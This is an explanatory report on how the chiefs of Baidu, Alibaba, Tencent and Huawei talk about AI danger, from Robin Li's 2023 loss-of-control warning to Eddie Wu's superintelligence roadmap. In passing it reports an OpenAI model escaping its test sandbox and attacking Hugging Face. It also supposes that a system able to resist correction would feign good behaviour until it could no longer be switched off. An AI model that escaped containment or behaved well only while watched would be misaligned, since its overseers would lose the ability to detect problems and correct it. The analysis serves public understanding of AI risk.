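# What the leaders of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei say about AI danger

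## Who are these leaders, and what counts as a remark on AI danger?

Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are four of China's largest technology companies, and all of them build artificial intelligence (AI). Their founders and chief executives often talk about AI, mostly about what it can do for customers and what it earns. They occasionally talk about its dangers, such as systems escaping human control, machines far surpassing people, and criminals gaining powerful new tools. These leaders decide how their companies develop and release AI, so their views on its dangers matter well beyond China.

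Their remarks need careful interpretation. The Chinese words for "safety" and "control" each have several meanings, and executives have different reasons to speak up in front of investors than in front of officials. Many of the speeches are publicly available only in summary.

### The companies and their speakers

Baidu runs a search engine, and its main app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026. It also makes the ERNIE large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and program), designs Kunlun AI chips, and operates driverless taxis. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) puts its AI revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at 13.2 billion yuan, or 53% of what the company calls its general business. Robin Li (李彦宏), the founder, speaks for the company in public. Shen Dou, who heads the cloud division, also spoke on the November 2026 earnings call, according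 to *财报公告* (财新网, 2026), a sponsored article on the Caixin news site.

Alibaba's oldest business is online shopping. Its fastest-growing large business is cloud computing, which rents out computers and software over the internet. 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at 271.5 billion yuan. AI cloud and computing services brought in 61 billion of that, up 53% from a year earlier. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and its subsidiary T-Head designs the Zhenwu AI chips. Eddie Wu (吴泳铭, Wu Yongming) is the group's chief executive.

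Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging and payments app, which together with its mainland version had 1.45 billion monthly accounts in September 2026. Games still bring in about a third of the company's revenue, according to its filing, 腾讯's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Its AI models are called Hunyuan, and the newest is Hy4, from November 2026. Its office assistant, WorkBuddy, has more than ten million daily users. Pony Ma (马化腾, Ma Huateng) is chairman and chief executive. Tencent's chief AI scientist also speaks in public.

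Huawei sells telephone network equipment, smartphones and cloud services, and had revenue of 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Names Wang Tao Vice Chairman in Leadership Reshuffle* (2026). It has its own Pangu models, but it plays a larger role in Chinese AI as a hardware maker. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026 it exhibited the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of its Ascend chips so that they work like one computer. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese engineers at the conference said Huawei's chips were still about two generations behind the best foreign ones.

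Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, does not run the company. Three deputy chairs take six-month turns as "rotating chair", and Huawei's *Executives* page describes the rotating chair as the company's foremost leader during the term. Eric Xu (徐直军, Xu Zhijun) took over the role from David Wang on 1 October 2026 and will serve until the end of March 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman*. A remark Xu made between terms therefore came from a deputy chair, one of several senior figures. 凤凰网科技's *华为管理层更新* (2026) lists the founder, Ren Zhengfei (任正非), among the ordinary directors, but his influence on what Huawei people think and say owes little to that position.

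### Where they speak

The World AI Conference (WAIC) has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018, with strong state backing. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the 2025 edition, and Xi Jinping gave the keynote in 2026. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended in 2026, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that officials and academics chose their words carefully on stage while companies listened for policy guidance they might gain from following. Executives who speak there therefore have an incentive to sound like the government.

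Speakers at WAIC can warn about AI danger. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation that works on AI safety in China, reports that Zheng Nanning, a senior computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned about AI that improves itself at that year's main forum. At another flagship session, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government-affiliated think tank, warned that people could use advanced AI to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. So a company leader who keeps to pleasantries at WAIC is not obeying a ban on the subject. But a chief executive may reasonably feel less free to speak than Zheng and Yu, who have no products awaiting a regulator's approval.

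The companies use their own conferences to sell their products. Baidu has Baidu World, Alibaba has the Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, Tencent has its Global Digital Ecosystem Conference and Huawei has Huawei Connect. The audience is mostly customers, software developers and journalists. At Baidu World on 12 November 2026, Robin Li repeated a complaint Baidu had heard from other companies, that spending on AI keeps rising but revenue and profit do not. Li's answer was to reorganise the whole firm around AI, and Baidu used the same event to launch a marketplace for AI models. Speakers at these events have much less reason to raise a danger that nobody can remedy than a problem their company sells a remedy for.

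Executives of publicly traded companies hold earnings calls every quarter, where they present results and take questions from financial analysts. Huawei's shares do not trade on any exchange, so it has no such calls. The analysts want to know whether the companies will recover the money they spend on AI. This question is pressing for Tencent, which put 81.4 billion yuan into capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 while its operating profit fell 7%. By mid-November its market value had dropped 37% since the start of the year, which 乐天 (2026), in *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用 腾讯市值却创今年新低*, blames partly on that spending. Executives can help justify such sums by talking about vastly more capable machines, but it is harder to see what they gain with this audience by adding that people might be unable to stop those machines.

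Governments are part of the audience for interviews with foreign media. Graylin and colleagues found that Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying to get off American restriction lists, while Huawei had accepted its listing as permanent. Alibaba's and Tencent's leaders presumably have more to gain abroad than Huawei's from sounding responsible and cooperative.

Talks to staff become public when somebody leaks them or the company releases them. A leader talking to employees wants effort and loyalty, and may be blunter than usual about competitors, sanctions or the company's survival. Readers can easily mistake bluntness on those subjects for candour about AI.

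### Five dangers under one name

When an executive mentions the "risks of AI", the phrase can refer to at least five things, and they have little in common.

Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways people did not intend and cannot stop or correct. Zheng warned of this at WAIC, saying that once AI directs its own training, its development could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". In a partial example from July 2026, an OpenAI model, without being asked to, got out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which the company was testing it, and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

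In misuse, the system does what a user with bad intentions wants, such as to commit fraud, break into a network or make a weapon. A company can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are and refusing certain requests, but those measures would do little about loss of control, in which a system pursues the wrong goal even for an honest customer.

These speeches often present job losses as good news. Baidu's sponsored article on Caixin describes a new graduate who used an AI agent to finish in one day a task that had previously taken people in five different roles at least ten days. That is a saving for a customer, but someone in one of the other four roles might see it differently. A remark about job losses counts as a remark on AI danger only if it considers that worker's point of view.

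Accidents are failures of systems doing ordinary work. Baidu says its driverless taxis have covered more than 390 million kilometres with an excellent safety record, meaning that they seldom hurt anyone on the road. This is a serious engineering claim, but it has no bearing on whether a much more capable system would stay under human control.

The last danger is financial, because companies may never earn back the money they are spending on AI. The same Caixin article cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which 80% said AI had made them personally more efficient but only 37% said it had added to their employer's operating profit. A chief executive who warns of a "bubble" is worried about this gap, and could still think AI is harmless or too weak to be dangerous.

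Remarks on other subjects can easily be mistaken for remarks on AI danger. On Alibaba's earnings call of 19 November 2026, Eddie Wu said that the pace of long-term model development would become "more controllable" as capacity expanded in 2027 and 2028, in the wording of Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). He was talking about chip supply. With more of its own chips in production, Alibaba could better plan when its next models appear. The remark concerns, at most, the risk of running short of hardware, though out of context it could pass for a promise to develop AI cautiously.

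### AGI, superintelligence and the words for control

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (通用人工智能, tongyong rengong zhineng), is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI (超级人工智能, chaoji rengong zhineng), far exceeds people across most of that work. Neither term has an agreed test, and speakers adjust the definitions to suit themselves. Graylin and colleagues heard people across Chinese laboratories describe AGI modestly, as "smart enough to do human work", without suggesting that it would be conscious or godlike. The laboratories treated it as one long-term goal among several. A Chinese executive who says AGI is close may therefore be claiming much less than an American listener would assume.

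The two control words are *shikong* (失控), which joins the characters for "lose" and "control", and *kekong* (可控), which joins "can" and "control" and is usually translated as "controllable". *Kekong* is much vaguer in practice, though the two look like opposites. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's collection, notes that *kekong* appears throughout Chinese AI policy and may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An executive who promises "controllable AI" could therefore mean only that the chips come from China. This last sense is familiar in Chinese industrial policy from the set phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "self-reliant and controllable", which officials apply to chips and software that no foreign government can cut off.

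*Shikong* is the stronger signal, though in everyday Chinese it can also describe a skidding car or a runaway budget. Arcesati interprets it in Xi's 2026 speech as AI systems going wrong. A remark using either word concerns loss of control if it is about people controlling the behaviour of an AI system, but not if it is about China controlling its supply chain or regulators controlling what a chatbot may write.

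*Anquan* (安全) causes similar trouble, because it means both "safety" and "security". People close to China's regulators told Graylin that in AI policy the word in practice means security and control of information, including whether a chatbot avoids politically sensitive topics. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, agrees that it has mostly referred to public safety and social stability, but he saw signs at WAIC 2026 that it was starting to cover loss of control and dangerous misuse too. If Triolo is right, a call for "AI safety" from 2023 deserves a more cautious reading than the same call from late 2026.

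### How far the record can be trusted

The best evidence is a full recording or transcript in the language the speaker used. It includes the questions as well as the answers, so a reader can tell whether an executive raised a danger unprompted or only when pressed. Only a full record can show what someone left out, though an omission is weak evidence on an earnings call where no analyst asked about AI danger.

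Most of the record is less complete than that. 第一财经's *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026) is a digest (摘要) of a press roundtable that Eric Xu held during Huawei Connect, and its headline is about Huawei's new computing architecture. It is useful for what Xu said about chips, but we can't tell from it whether reporters asked about anything else. Premier Li's 2025 WAIC speech shows how much a summary can leave out. The government published only a summary, which added little to the previous year's positions, but Concordia AI staff who attended heard Li discuss some of the topics in greater depth.

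Direct quotations can also mislead. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) quotes Pony Ma on Tencent's recent progress with Hy4 and WorkBuddy. Almost the same sentences appear in the business review of the company's results filing. Ma no doubt approved them, but they are corporate prose and reveal little about how he personally thinks. Sponsored articles call for caution too, because even if the quotations are accurate, the company has paid for the setting in which they appear.

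Translation also makes remarks harder to interpret. Global Times, a state newspaper, rendered Wu's words in English as "more controllable", and the Chinese may or may not have been *kekong*. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, reporting on the same call, leads with Wu's forecast that domestic computing power will make up a growing share of what Alibaba uses and become the main driver of its cloud revenue growth. Both reports are consistent with Wu talking about chips, so that reading is fairly secure. It would be much less secure if it rested on a single translated phrase.

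Leaked talks are the hardest to weigh. They are useful because the speaker was not performing for the public, but the text may be incomplete, and whoever leaked it had reasons for doing so. When a company releases an internal talk, the wording is more reliable, but the remarks can no longer be treated as private, because someone at headquarters has read them and decided that outsiders should see them.

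## What does Robin Li of Baidu say about AI danger?

Robin Li has talked about the risks of AI since at least 2018, and he worries most that there will be too little of it. He has said that humanity's greatest danger is a failure to innovate, that AI improves too slowly, and that companies may never profit from it. In a May 2023 speech, he also warned about losing control of advanced AI, and he may have been the first chief executive of a large Chinese technology company to do so. He does not return to the subject in his best-documented remarks since then.

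### Ethics before the chatbots

In January 2018, when Li was on the cover of Time's Asian edition, he answered Elon Musk of Tesla and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had both called AI a big threat to human society. Li said that people can make the world safe, and that although nuclear weapons had killed many people, "we can control this weapon" (Yao, 2018, *Time Asia cover labels Baidu's Li 'The Innovator'*).

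The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. Somebody has to decide to use a nuclear weapon, so controlling the weapons means controlling the few governments that own them. Musk and Hawking feared a different problem, machines that would act against people's wishes. Governments also showed little foresight about nuclear weapons. They signed the main treaty against their spread in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

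Li was blunter about jobs, saying that many people would undoubtedly lose theirs to AI and that the answer was to keep innovating until there were new ones.

Baidu's four ethical principles for AI, which Li proposed, also date from 2018. The investment manager Hermes Investment, citing Baidu's 2020 report on social and environmental matters, lists "safety and controllability" as the highest. Others concern equal access to technology and helping people to learn and grow. The Chinese term for the top principle, *anquan kekong* (安全可控), combines two of the most ambiguous words in Chinese AI policy. It could apply to a machine that escapes human control, but equally to a hacked car or a stolen database.

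At WAIC in September 2018, Li told companies to build security and ethics into all their operations, according to Yicai's *AI to Drive Modernization, Baidu CEO Robin Li Says at WAIC*. The next month, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an international group of companies and charities. In its announcement, the partnership cited Baidu's rules for driverless vehicles and a July safety report on them as examples of the company's concern about unintended consequences.

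In March 2019, Li called for government-led research into AI ethics at the annual meeting of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body he belonged to. He also spoke of a "new relationship between machines and humans" (Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened*, 2019). He warned that careless use of personal data could lead to leaks and said that Chinese discussion of AI ethics had only just begun (Technology Times, 2019). On another occasion, Li argued that Chinese consumers are often willing to give up some personal data for convenience, as long as companies protect their privacy (Pandaily's *Baidu CEO*).

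In 2019, Li wanted the government to start researching principles early. Such research is much less restrictive than binding rules, but his later advice to regulators has a different emphasis.

### Two speeches in May 2023

Baidu launched its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed the letter.

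At the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin on 18 May, Li said he was not worried that large models would reduce the number of jobs, because past industrial revolutions had destroyed some kinds of work and created many others. He said the greatest danger to humanity was the unpredictable risk of carrying on by inertia, without inventing or progressing, rather than the uncertainty that innovation brings. Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans* and China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) both report this passage, and neither reports him mentioning the open letter. His argument still works as a reply to the letter, because it treats a lack of progress as dangerous too.

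Stopping innovation does harm people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that nobody has invented yet. But Li was comparing innovation with no innovation at all, and the letter had asked for a six-month delay to one kind of model. To show that such a delay would do more harm than good, he would have had to estimate how much harm it would cause and how much it could improve safety. The argument from history also has a gap, because earlier machines took over some tasks while people remained better at others. An AI that could do most intellectual work would compete with people for the new jobs too.

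Li sounded different eight days later, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 26 May. He spent most of his speech on the benefits of large models but also called for preventing the loss of control of advanced AI. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #1* that it knew of no earlier public reference to loss of control by the chief executive of a major Chinese technology company. Li wanted the countries with advanced AI to cooperate on rules, and framed this with one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans, the "community of common destiny for humankind".

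Li gave this warning more than three years before Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, which Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's collection, identifies as his speech at WAIC in July 2026. So it would be wrong to dismiss the warning as an echo of Xi, even though the occasion was very official and Xi had sent a letter of congratulation. But Li used the warning to argue that a country has to get to the card table before it can have any say in the rules. On that view, worry about losing control is a further reason to build advanced AI quickly.

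By late June Li was describing how to manage the risk. *Building secure, trusted AI* (Ma Qing, 2023) reports that, in a speech in Qufu, Li called for legal and ethical frameworks and said that risk prevention should be a priority. He also wanted mechanisms that allowed for experiment, adaptation and correction. In July the government made Baidu one of the leaders of a task force on standards for large language models. That autumn Li told TIME that the government's mood had "morphed into a more build-than-regulate mindset", and he was hopeful that Baidu could soon offer its services widely.

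In November, Li called building AI models an "enormous waste of social resources". Confino (2023) points out, in *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*, that Baidu had released its latest model a month earlier. According to the headline of a similar report by Tom's Hardware, Li's reason was that China had too many models and few real uses for them. He was not saying that models are harmful.

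### The fear that AI is too slow

On 22 May 2024, Li appeared with the advertising executive Maurice Lévy at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. He said many people expected AGI within two to five years, but it would probably take more than ten. According to Yicai, he concluded, "The fear is that AI technology isn't improving fast enough."

His reason was economic. A country's output is its population multiplied by what each person produces, and AI as good as humans would remove the limit that population sets. France, which Li said had around 80 million people, could have the productivity of eight billion. That hundredfold increase explains why he was impatient. It would also mean that artificial workers outnumbered French people by about a hundred to one, so it would matter a great deal whether anyone could correct or stop them. Li had told guests at the Élysée Palace the day before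 that companies must develop AI in a socially responsible way, but Yicai's account of the Paris talk does not mention how to supervise such a workforce.

AI has sped up considerably since then, and Li's complaint about its pace now looks misplaced. In November 2025 he said that a year earlier he could not have imagined how powerful it would look. Chatbots have turned into agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026) reports Baidu's figures: in one year the number of agents active inside the company each day rose from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million. The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face followed in July 2026. Li's forecast that AGI will arrive in 2034 at the earliest could still be right, but it looks much less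 certain than it did in Paris.

### The TIME interview

Li's fullest statement in English is an interview with Charlie Campbell of TIME at the Baidu World conference in November 2025. TIME published a condensed and edited version in January 2026, along with a short video, *Robin Li on How China Views AI Differently Than the U.S.*

Campbell asked whether it helped for Americans to talk about AI as an arms race. Li replied that mainstream opinion in the United States treats AGI like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, while China cares more about applications, especially in its factories. He said he did not think much about AGI and was "not even convinced" that it could exist, if the term means one model that is better than anyone at everything. He expected no company, including OpenAI and Google, to produce a model that was best at everything. Baidu trains its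 models for the jobs it needs done, such as search and the digital presenters that sell goods in live video streams.

This is a much stricter definition of AGI than the usual one. Even if Li is right that no model will ever be best at everything, people could still lose control of one that is very good at a few things. The model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment needed to be good at breaking into computers, but it didn't need to be good at writing sales scripts.

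Li made a better argument when he said that even someone as clever as Einstein can't solve a problem without knowing that it exists. This is a fair objection to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would transform the economy overnight, because much of what factory and office workers know is not written down. But Baidu is working to remove that obstacle. At Baidu World a year later, Li advised companies to record what their employees know so that AI agents can reuse it.

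Li brought up the safety debate himself when Campbell asked about regulatory and other obstacles to the wider use of AI. He recalled that in early 2023 American opinion leaders had said AI was very dangerous and had wanted a six-month delay to make sure it was safe or "aligned with our value system". He said that "nothing really happened" in China, where people did not talk much about regulating AI, but regulations were guiding the technology. He did not say whether he thought the Americans had been right about the danger.

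Campbell then asked whether it was reckless of the United States to drop its safeguards and race ahead. Li said there should be guardrails, but that rules must not slow innovation. He said regulators could hardly be expected to understand the technology better than the models' developers do. In his view, they should stay half a step behind it, watch how it evolves, and then put in the right rules.

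His answer on jobs had changed since Tianjin. He still thought that technology would create more work in the long run, but he now accepted that AI would reduce employment in the near term and that society had to find ways to handle it. His example of new work was data labelling, in which people mark up examples for AI to learn from. Baidu had helped cities set up labelling centres that employ thousands of people. These centres do help with the problem, but they employ few people compared with the number of office jobs that Baidu's agents are meant to make more productive.

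### When half a step behind is too late

Li's rule is sensible for many products. If a driverless taxi crashes, everyone can see it, the crash hurts a small number of people, and the operator can take the fleet off the road while engineers fix the fault. A city can license fifty cars, count the accidents and then decide whether to license five hundred more. If a regulator wrote the rules before any cars were on the road, they would probably cover the wrong things. Li's rule fits job losses less well because they build up over months or years, but a government that notices late can still pay for retraining or raise benefits. A data leak is harder to repair, since nobody can get the data back, but a regulation written after the first leak still protects the next customer.

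In each of these cases the first failure is small enough to learn from, but the first loss of control may not be. A system that could resist correction would have a reason to behave well as long as people could still switch it off, so a regulator who watched how it evolved might see nothing wrong until it was too late to act. Some kinds of misuse have the same problem. If a model helped someone release an engineered virus, a rule against such help would come after the virus had spread.

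Open-weight models make the delay more dangerous, because their makers can't recall them. Li told TIME that what companies call open source is usually open weight, which means anyone can get the trained model but not the data used to train it. He also said Baidu had always embraced the open-source community. If such a model turned out to have a dangerous ability, a regulator half a step behind could ban further downloads, but existing copies would still work.

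The best reply is Li's own point that regulators know less than developers. This is true, and it matters more as AI develops faster. A government that tried in 2023 to list the dangerous abilities of 2026 would have missed some and banned some harmless things, and the mistakes would have hurt Chinese companies and their customers. Even developers can't predict far ahead. Asked how AI would change society in ten years, Li told TIME there was "huge uncertainty".

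But this is a stronger argument against detailed predictions than against acting early. A rule can require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and to show that staff can shut it down, without the regulator having to guess what the tests will find. Such a rule uses what the developer knows. Complying would take time, and tests can miss things, so Li could fairly ask for a narrow rule. Regulating late doesn't close the knowledge gap either, unless the regulator learns from the harm itself, and the rule should prevent that harm if it is irreversible.

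China's own experience is mixed evidence for Li's view. Its first rules on generative AI went from draft to publication in three months in 2023, according to Concordia AI, so its regulators can follow new technology quite closely. But those rules came out in July, before Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the general public at the end of August. Li also acknowledged in the interview that companies in China often need permission before they can release a foundation model or put a driverless car on the road, so the system he praised for guiding new technology partly regulates it in advance.

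Other Chinese figures make exceptions that Li did not. When an interviewer asked Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who advises the government on AI, whether governance should prevent problems before they arise, he said it depends on the type of risk. In the version published by Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, he called loss of control the most concerning type. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) translates Xi's 2026 speech as calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. Early warning is compatible with watching and waiting, up to a point, but forestalling loss of control means acting before it happens. Li gave his interview eight months before that speech and may put the matter differently now.

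### Bubbles and robotaxis

Li spoke about AI's financial risks at the APEC CEO Summit, a meeting of business leaders from around the Pacific, in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026. He said most companies had yet to see much revenue or profit from AI, and that if that did not change, the fear of a bubble "could well become a reality" (AsiaOne, *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble*, 2026). He had warned of a bubble in 2024 and again to TIME.

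In the TIME interview, Li explains how he thinks the bubble would burst. He describes the industry as a pyramid in which chipmakers capture most of the value, model developers perhaps a tenth as much, and application makers even less. But the money ultimately has to come from the applications, because they are what other businesses use. If those businesses gain nothing, they stop paying, and then nobody can afford the models or the chips. In Shenzhen he compared AI to the electric motor, which added little to economic output until the invention of the assembly line. The Shanghai news site The Paper reports that his word for 2026 was "most urgent", and that the urgent task was to find uses that suit AI.

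Li's warning about an AI bubble is a serious economic argument, and it is also a sales pitch. Baidu sells applications and had just launched an exchange where AI providers sell directly to customers. It also had its own reason for urgency, having reported a sixth straight quarterly fall in revenue the day before, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC峰会警示AI泡沫* (2026). Li was not asking anyone to spend less, either. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) reports that he defended large investments in AI in February 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models had shaken the industry. His remedy for a bubble is to use AI in more places, sooner, whereas someone who feared losing control of AI would want to delay some of those uses.

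He also told the summit that driverless taxis are about ten times safer than human drivers. More than a million people die on the world's roads every year, so if the figure is right and the technology spreads, few uses of AI would save more lives. Caixin Global's *Driverless Cars to Operate on Public Roads In Next Few Years* (2018) reports that Li made a similar claim in March 2018, when he predicted that driverless cars would be on public roads within five years and that people would find them safer than cars with human drivers. By 2023 Baidu had 200 driverless taxis in Wuhan alone.

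The "ten times safer" figure is hard to assess. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026) reports it alongside Baidu's mileage but doesn't explain how it was calculated. The figure could refer to deaths, injuries, insurance claims or crashes of any kind, and the comparison could be with all drivers or only those on the same city streets.

The claim that Baidu's taxis are ten times safer than human drivers can hardly refer to deaths. American roads see roughly eight deaths per billion kilometres driven, so human drivers covering Baidu's 390 million kilometres would be involved in about three. Even if Baidu's taxis had never killed anyone, drivers no better than the American average would match that record by chance about one time in twenty. That would be decent evidence that the taxis are safer than those drivers, but far from enough to show that they are ten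 times safer. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so Baidu could use them to support the claim if it published the counts along with a fair human baseline.

### What Li says when someone asks

Li brings up the dangers of a bubble, slow progress and clumsy regulation unprompted. He talks fairly readily about jobs, and has become more candid about them. In March 2025, he named the shift in employment and the ethics of technology as challenges in a signed article for the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper (reprinted by ijiwei). He mentions accidents mainly as something AI prevents.

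In the remarks reported here, Li hardly mentions misuse and says nothing about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. He comes closest in his 2019 warning about personal data, which was about carelessness as much as crime. He clearly mentions loss of control only once, in May 2023. Most of these remarks are available only in news reports or edited interviews, so Li may well have said more than reporters published.

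Li's answers to direct questions are better evidence. In February 2025, he was asked about the risks of AI during an on-stage interview with a minister from the United Arab Emirates at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to the organisers' account, *Baidu's Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025), he acknowledged concerns about how fast the technology was moving and whether regulators were ready. The account then turns to robotaxis, which it describes as much safer than human drivers but held back by regulation. Li said Baidu needs about two weeks to set up its service in a new city, but approvals stretch that to six months. When TIME asked whether the American race was reckless, he again turned to the risk that rules would slow innovation.

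The setting doesn't fully explain this. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, sat on the same panel in Shenzhen. He also has products to sell and was more excited than Li about what was coming, but Yicai's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) reports that he named safety as a crucial challenge once robots enter more real-world settings. Li spoke about risk in general terms that day, saying that its existence was no reason to stop moving forward, that good policy could minimize it, and that everyone should be using the most advanced AI as early as possible.

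## What do Eddie Wu and other Alibaba leaders say about superintelligence?

Eddie Wu told an audience in Hangzhou in September 2025 that AGI was inevitable and that a superintelligence able to improve itself would follow. Robin Li, by contrast, told TIME that November that he did not think much about AGI. Wu has developed his forecast at three Apsara Conferences in a row, and he is optimistic about it. In his 2024 and 2025 speeches, whose full texts are public, he does not mention people losing control of AI or using it to do harm.

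### From the digital world to superintelligence

Wu took over Alibaba's cloud division in 2023 and first spoke at Apsara as its head on 19 September 2024. The company's news site, Alizila, published the speech in English as *AliViews* (2024). Wu said the greatest potential of generative AI lay in "taking over the digital world and altering the physical world", rather than in one or two new phone apps. He expected AI to "eventually control the digital world" and imagined factories where robots commanded by AI models build more robots. He said each family might soon own two or three robots. He thought all this could create ten or even a hundred times as much value as the mobile internet.

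Wu meant this as a business forecast, though someone who feared AI could have used much the same words as a warning. The only risk he named was that people who hesitated might miss out.

Wu went further in his speech of 24 September 2025, for which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the fullest English transcript. He described AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, whose purpose is to free people from 80% of their routine work. He said ASI would surpass human thinking and keep improving itself, though the usual definition of ASI does not require self-improvement. He expected ASI to produce new medicines and materials, clean energy, answers to climate change and interstellar travel.

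Wu divided the route to ASI into three stages. In the first, "emergence of intelligence", models train on the written knowledge on the internet and learn to hold conversations and reason in several steps. In the second, "autonomous action", they carry out tasks by using software tools, writing programs and operating devices. Wu said AI had reached this stage, and that there might one day be more agents and robots than people. In the third, "self-iteration", AI surpasses people.

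Wu gave two conditions for the third stage. The first is raw data from the physical world. He argued that AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and programming because people created those fields and recorded them in text, so a model can access everything in them. In most other fields it gets only what people have summarised. He gave the example of a car company planning next year's model. An AI that reads customer surveys gets second-hand opinions, but one with access to all the data from the cars themselves could design a better car than any human team. Similarly, driverless cars improved when engineers stopped writing rules and let them learn directly from sensor data.

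The other condition is self-learning. Wu expected that as models improved, they would build their own training systems, improve the flow of data into them and upgrade their own designs. Each task would provide feedback that adjusted the model slightly. After countless rounds, an early form of ASI would appear.

Both conditions would make AI harder to supervise, though Wu did not draw that conclusion. He said raw data would let AI find patterns "beyond human cognition". Engineers can crash-test a car whose design they don't fully understand, but safely testing an economic policy, or a new way to train the next model, is much harder. Self-learning removes another check, because people who run the training decide what to reward and can examine each version before they build the next. If the model does this itself, a small fault in its aims could pass from one version to another without anyone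 noticing.

In November 2025, Wu again presented three stages at the World Internet Conference, a state-backed event in Wuzhen. TMTPost's *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (2025) lists them as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI. These names describe how capable AI is and no longer refer to AI acting alone or improving itself.

### Self-improvement begins

Alibaba was still pursuing self-improvement at the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026. Wu presented recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to improve itself, as the specific path to superintelligence. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that by then Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max model had completed 33 useful rounds of improvement in just over a month with no human involvement.

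锌产业's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026) explains how this worked. The model looked for its own weaknesses in test logs and user feedback. It then generated training data to correct them, designed experiments and diagnosed the ones that failed. It tried the data on small models first, and only data that helped there was used to train the large one. Together with other training techniques, this raised the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used measure of AI ability, from 40 to 45. In a separate experiment, the model worked on part of a chip for more than 60 hours and reduced that part's area by 42%.

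This is still some way from Wu's third stage. The model was improving its training data, and the trials on small models limited the damage a bad idea could do. But only a year earlier, Wu had described this kind of work as still in the future. Alibaba presents the lack of human involvement as an achievement, and it is an engineering achievement. For judging safety, it would be more useful to know who examined the 33 rounds afterwards and what would have made them stop the run.

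Zhejiang Daily's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026) was also enthusiastic. It described recursive self-improvement as simply AI training itself, and said this opens up new possibilities for superintelligence. Two months earlier, Xi Jinping had called for measures to prevent loss of control.

### What Wu says about living with ASI

Near the end of his 2025 speech, Wu asked how people would live with an intelligence greater than their own, and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." As evidence, he said programmers can already give one instruction in the evening and have a working system by morning. He expected that everyone would eventually have the equivalent of 100 AI chips working for them around the clock.

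This shows only that today's AI is useful to people who can give it instructions, but the difficulty with a superintelligence is whether it would keep following them. Programmers can also test the system they find in the morning and discard it if it doesn't work.

Only three phrases in the rest of the speech come close to discussing danger. Wu said that AI in the second stage works towards "human-defined goals", but he didn't say this about the third stage. He mentioned privacy as a weakness of running models on remote computers. He also said that future models would "correct biases" by themselves, so correcting mistakes is another thing he expects AI to do without people. The 2024 speech contains nothing similar.

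The shorter transcript that the writer Afra Wang published with her essay on the speech leaves out both the question about coexistence and the phrase "human-defined goals".

Wu's roadmap to superintelligence has no list of risks, though such a roadmap is an obvious place to mention control, even at a sales event. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) points out that his stages resemble a Google DeepMind framework that ranks AI systems up to "superhuman". *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 paper that introduced the framework, also sets out degrees of autonomy and gives examples of the risks that come with each. For fully autonomous agents, the listed risks include misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

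### A thousand times as much thinking

In 2026 Wu drew an analogy with the Industrial Revolution, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). He said machines already do 99.9% of physical work and will eventually do 99.9% of thinking. He put their current share of thinking at less than 3%, and so concluded that machine thinking could still grow by a factor of tens of thousands.

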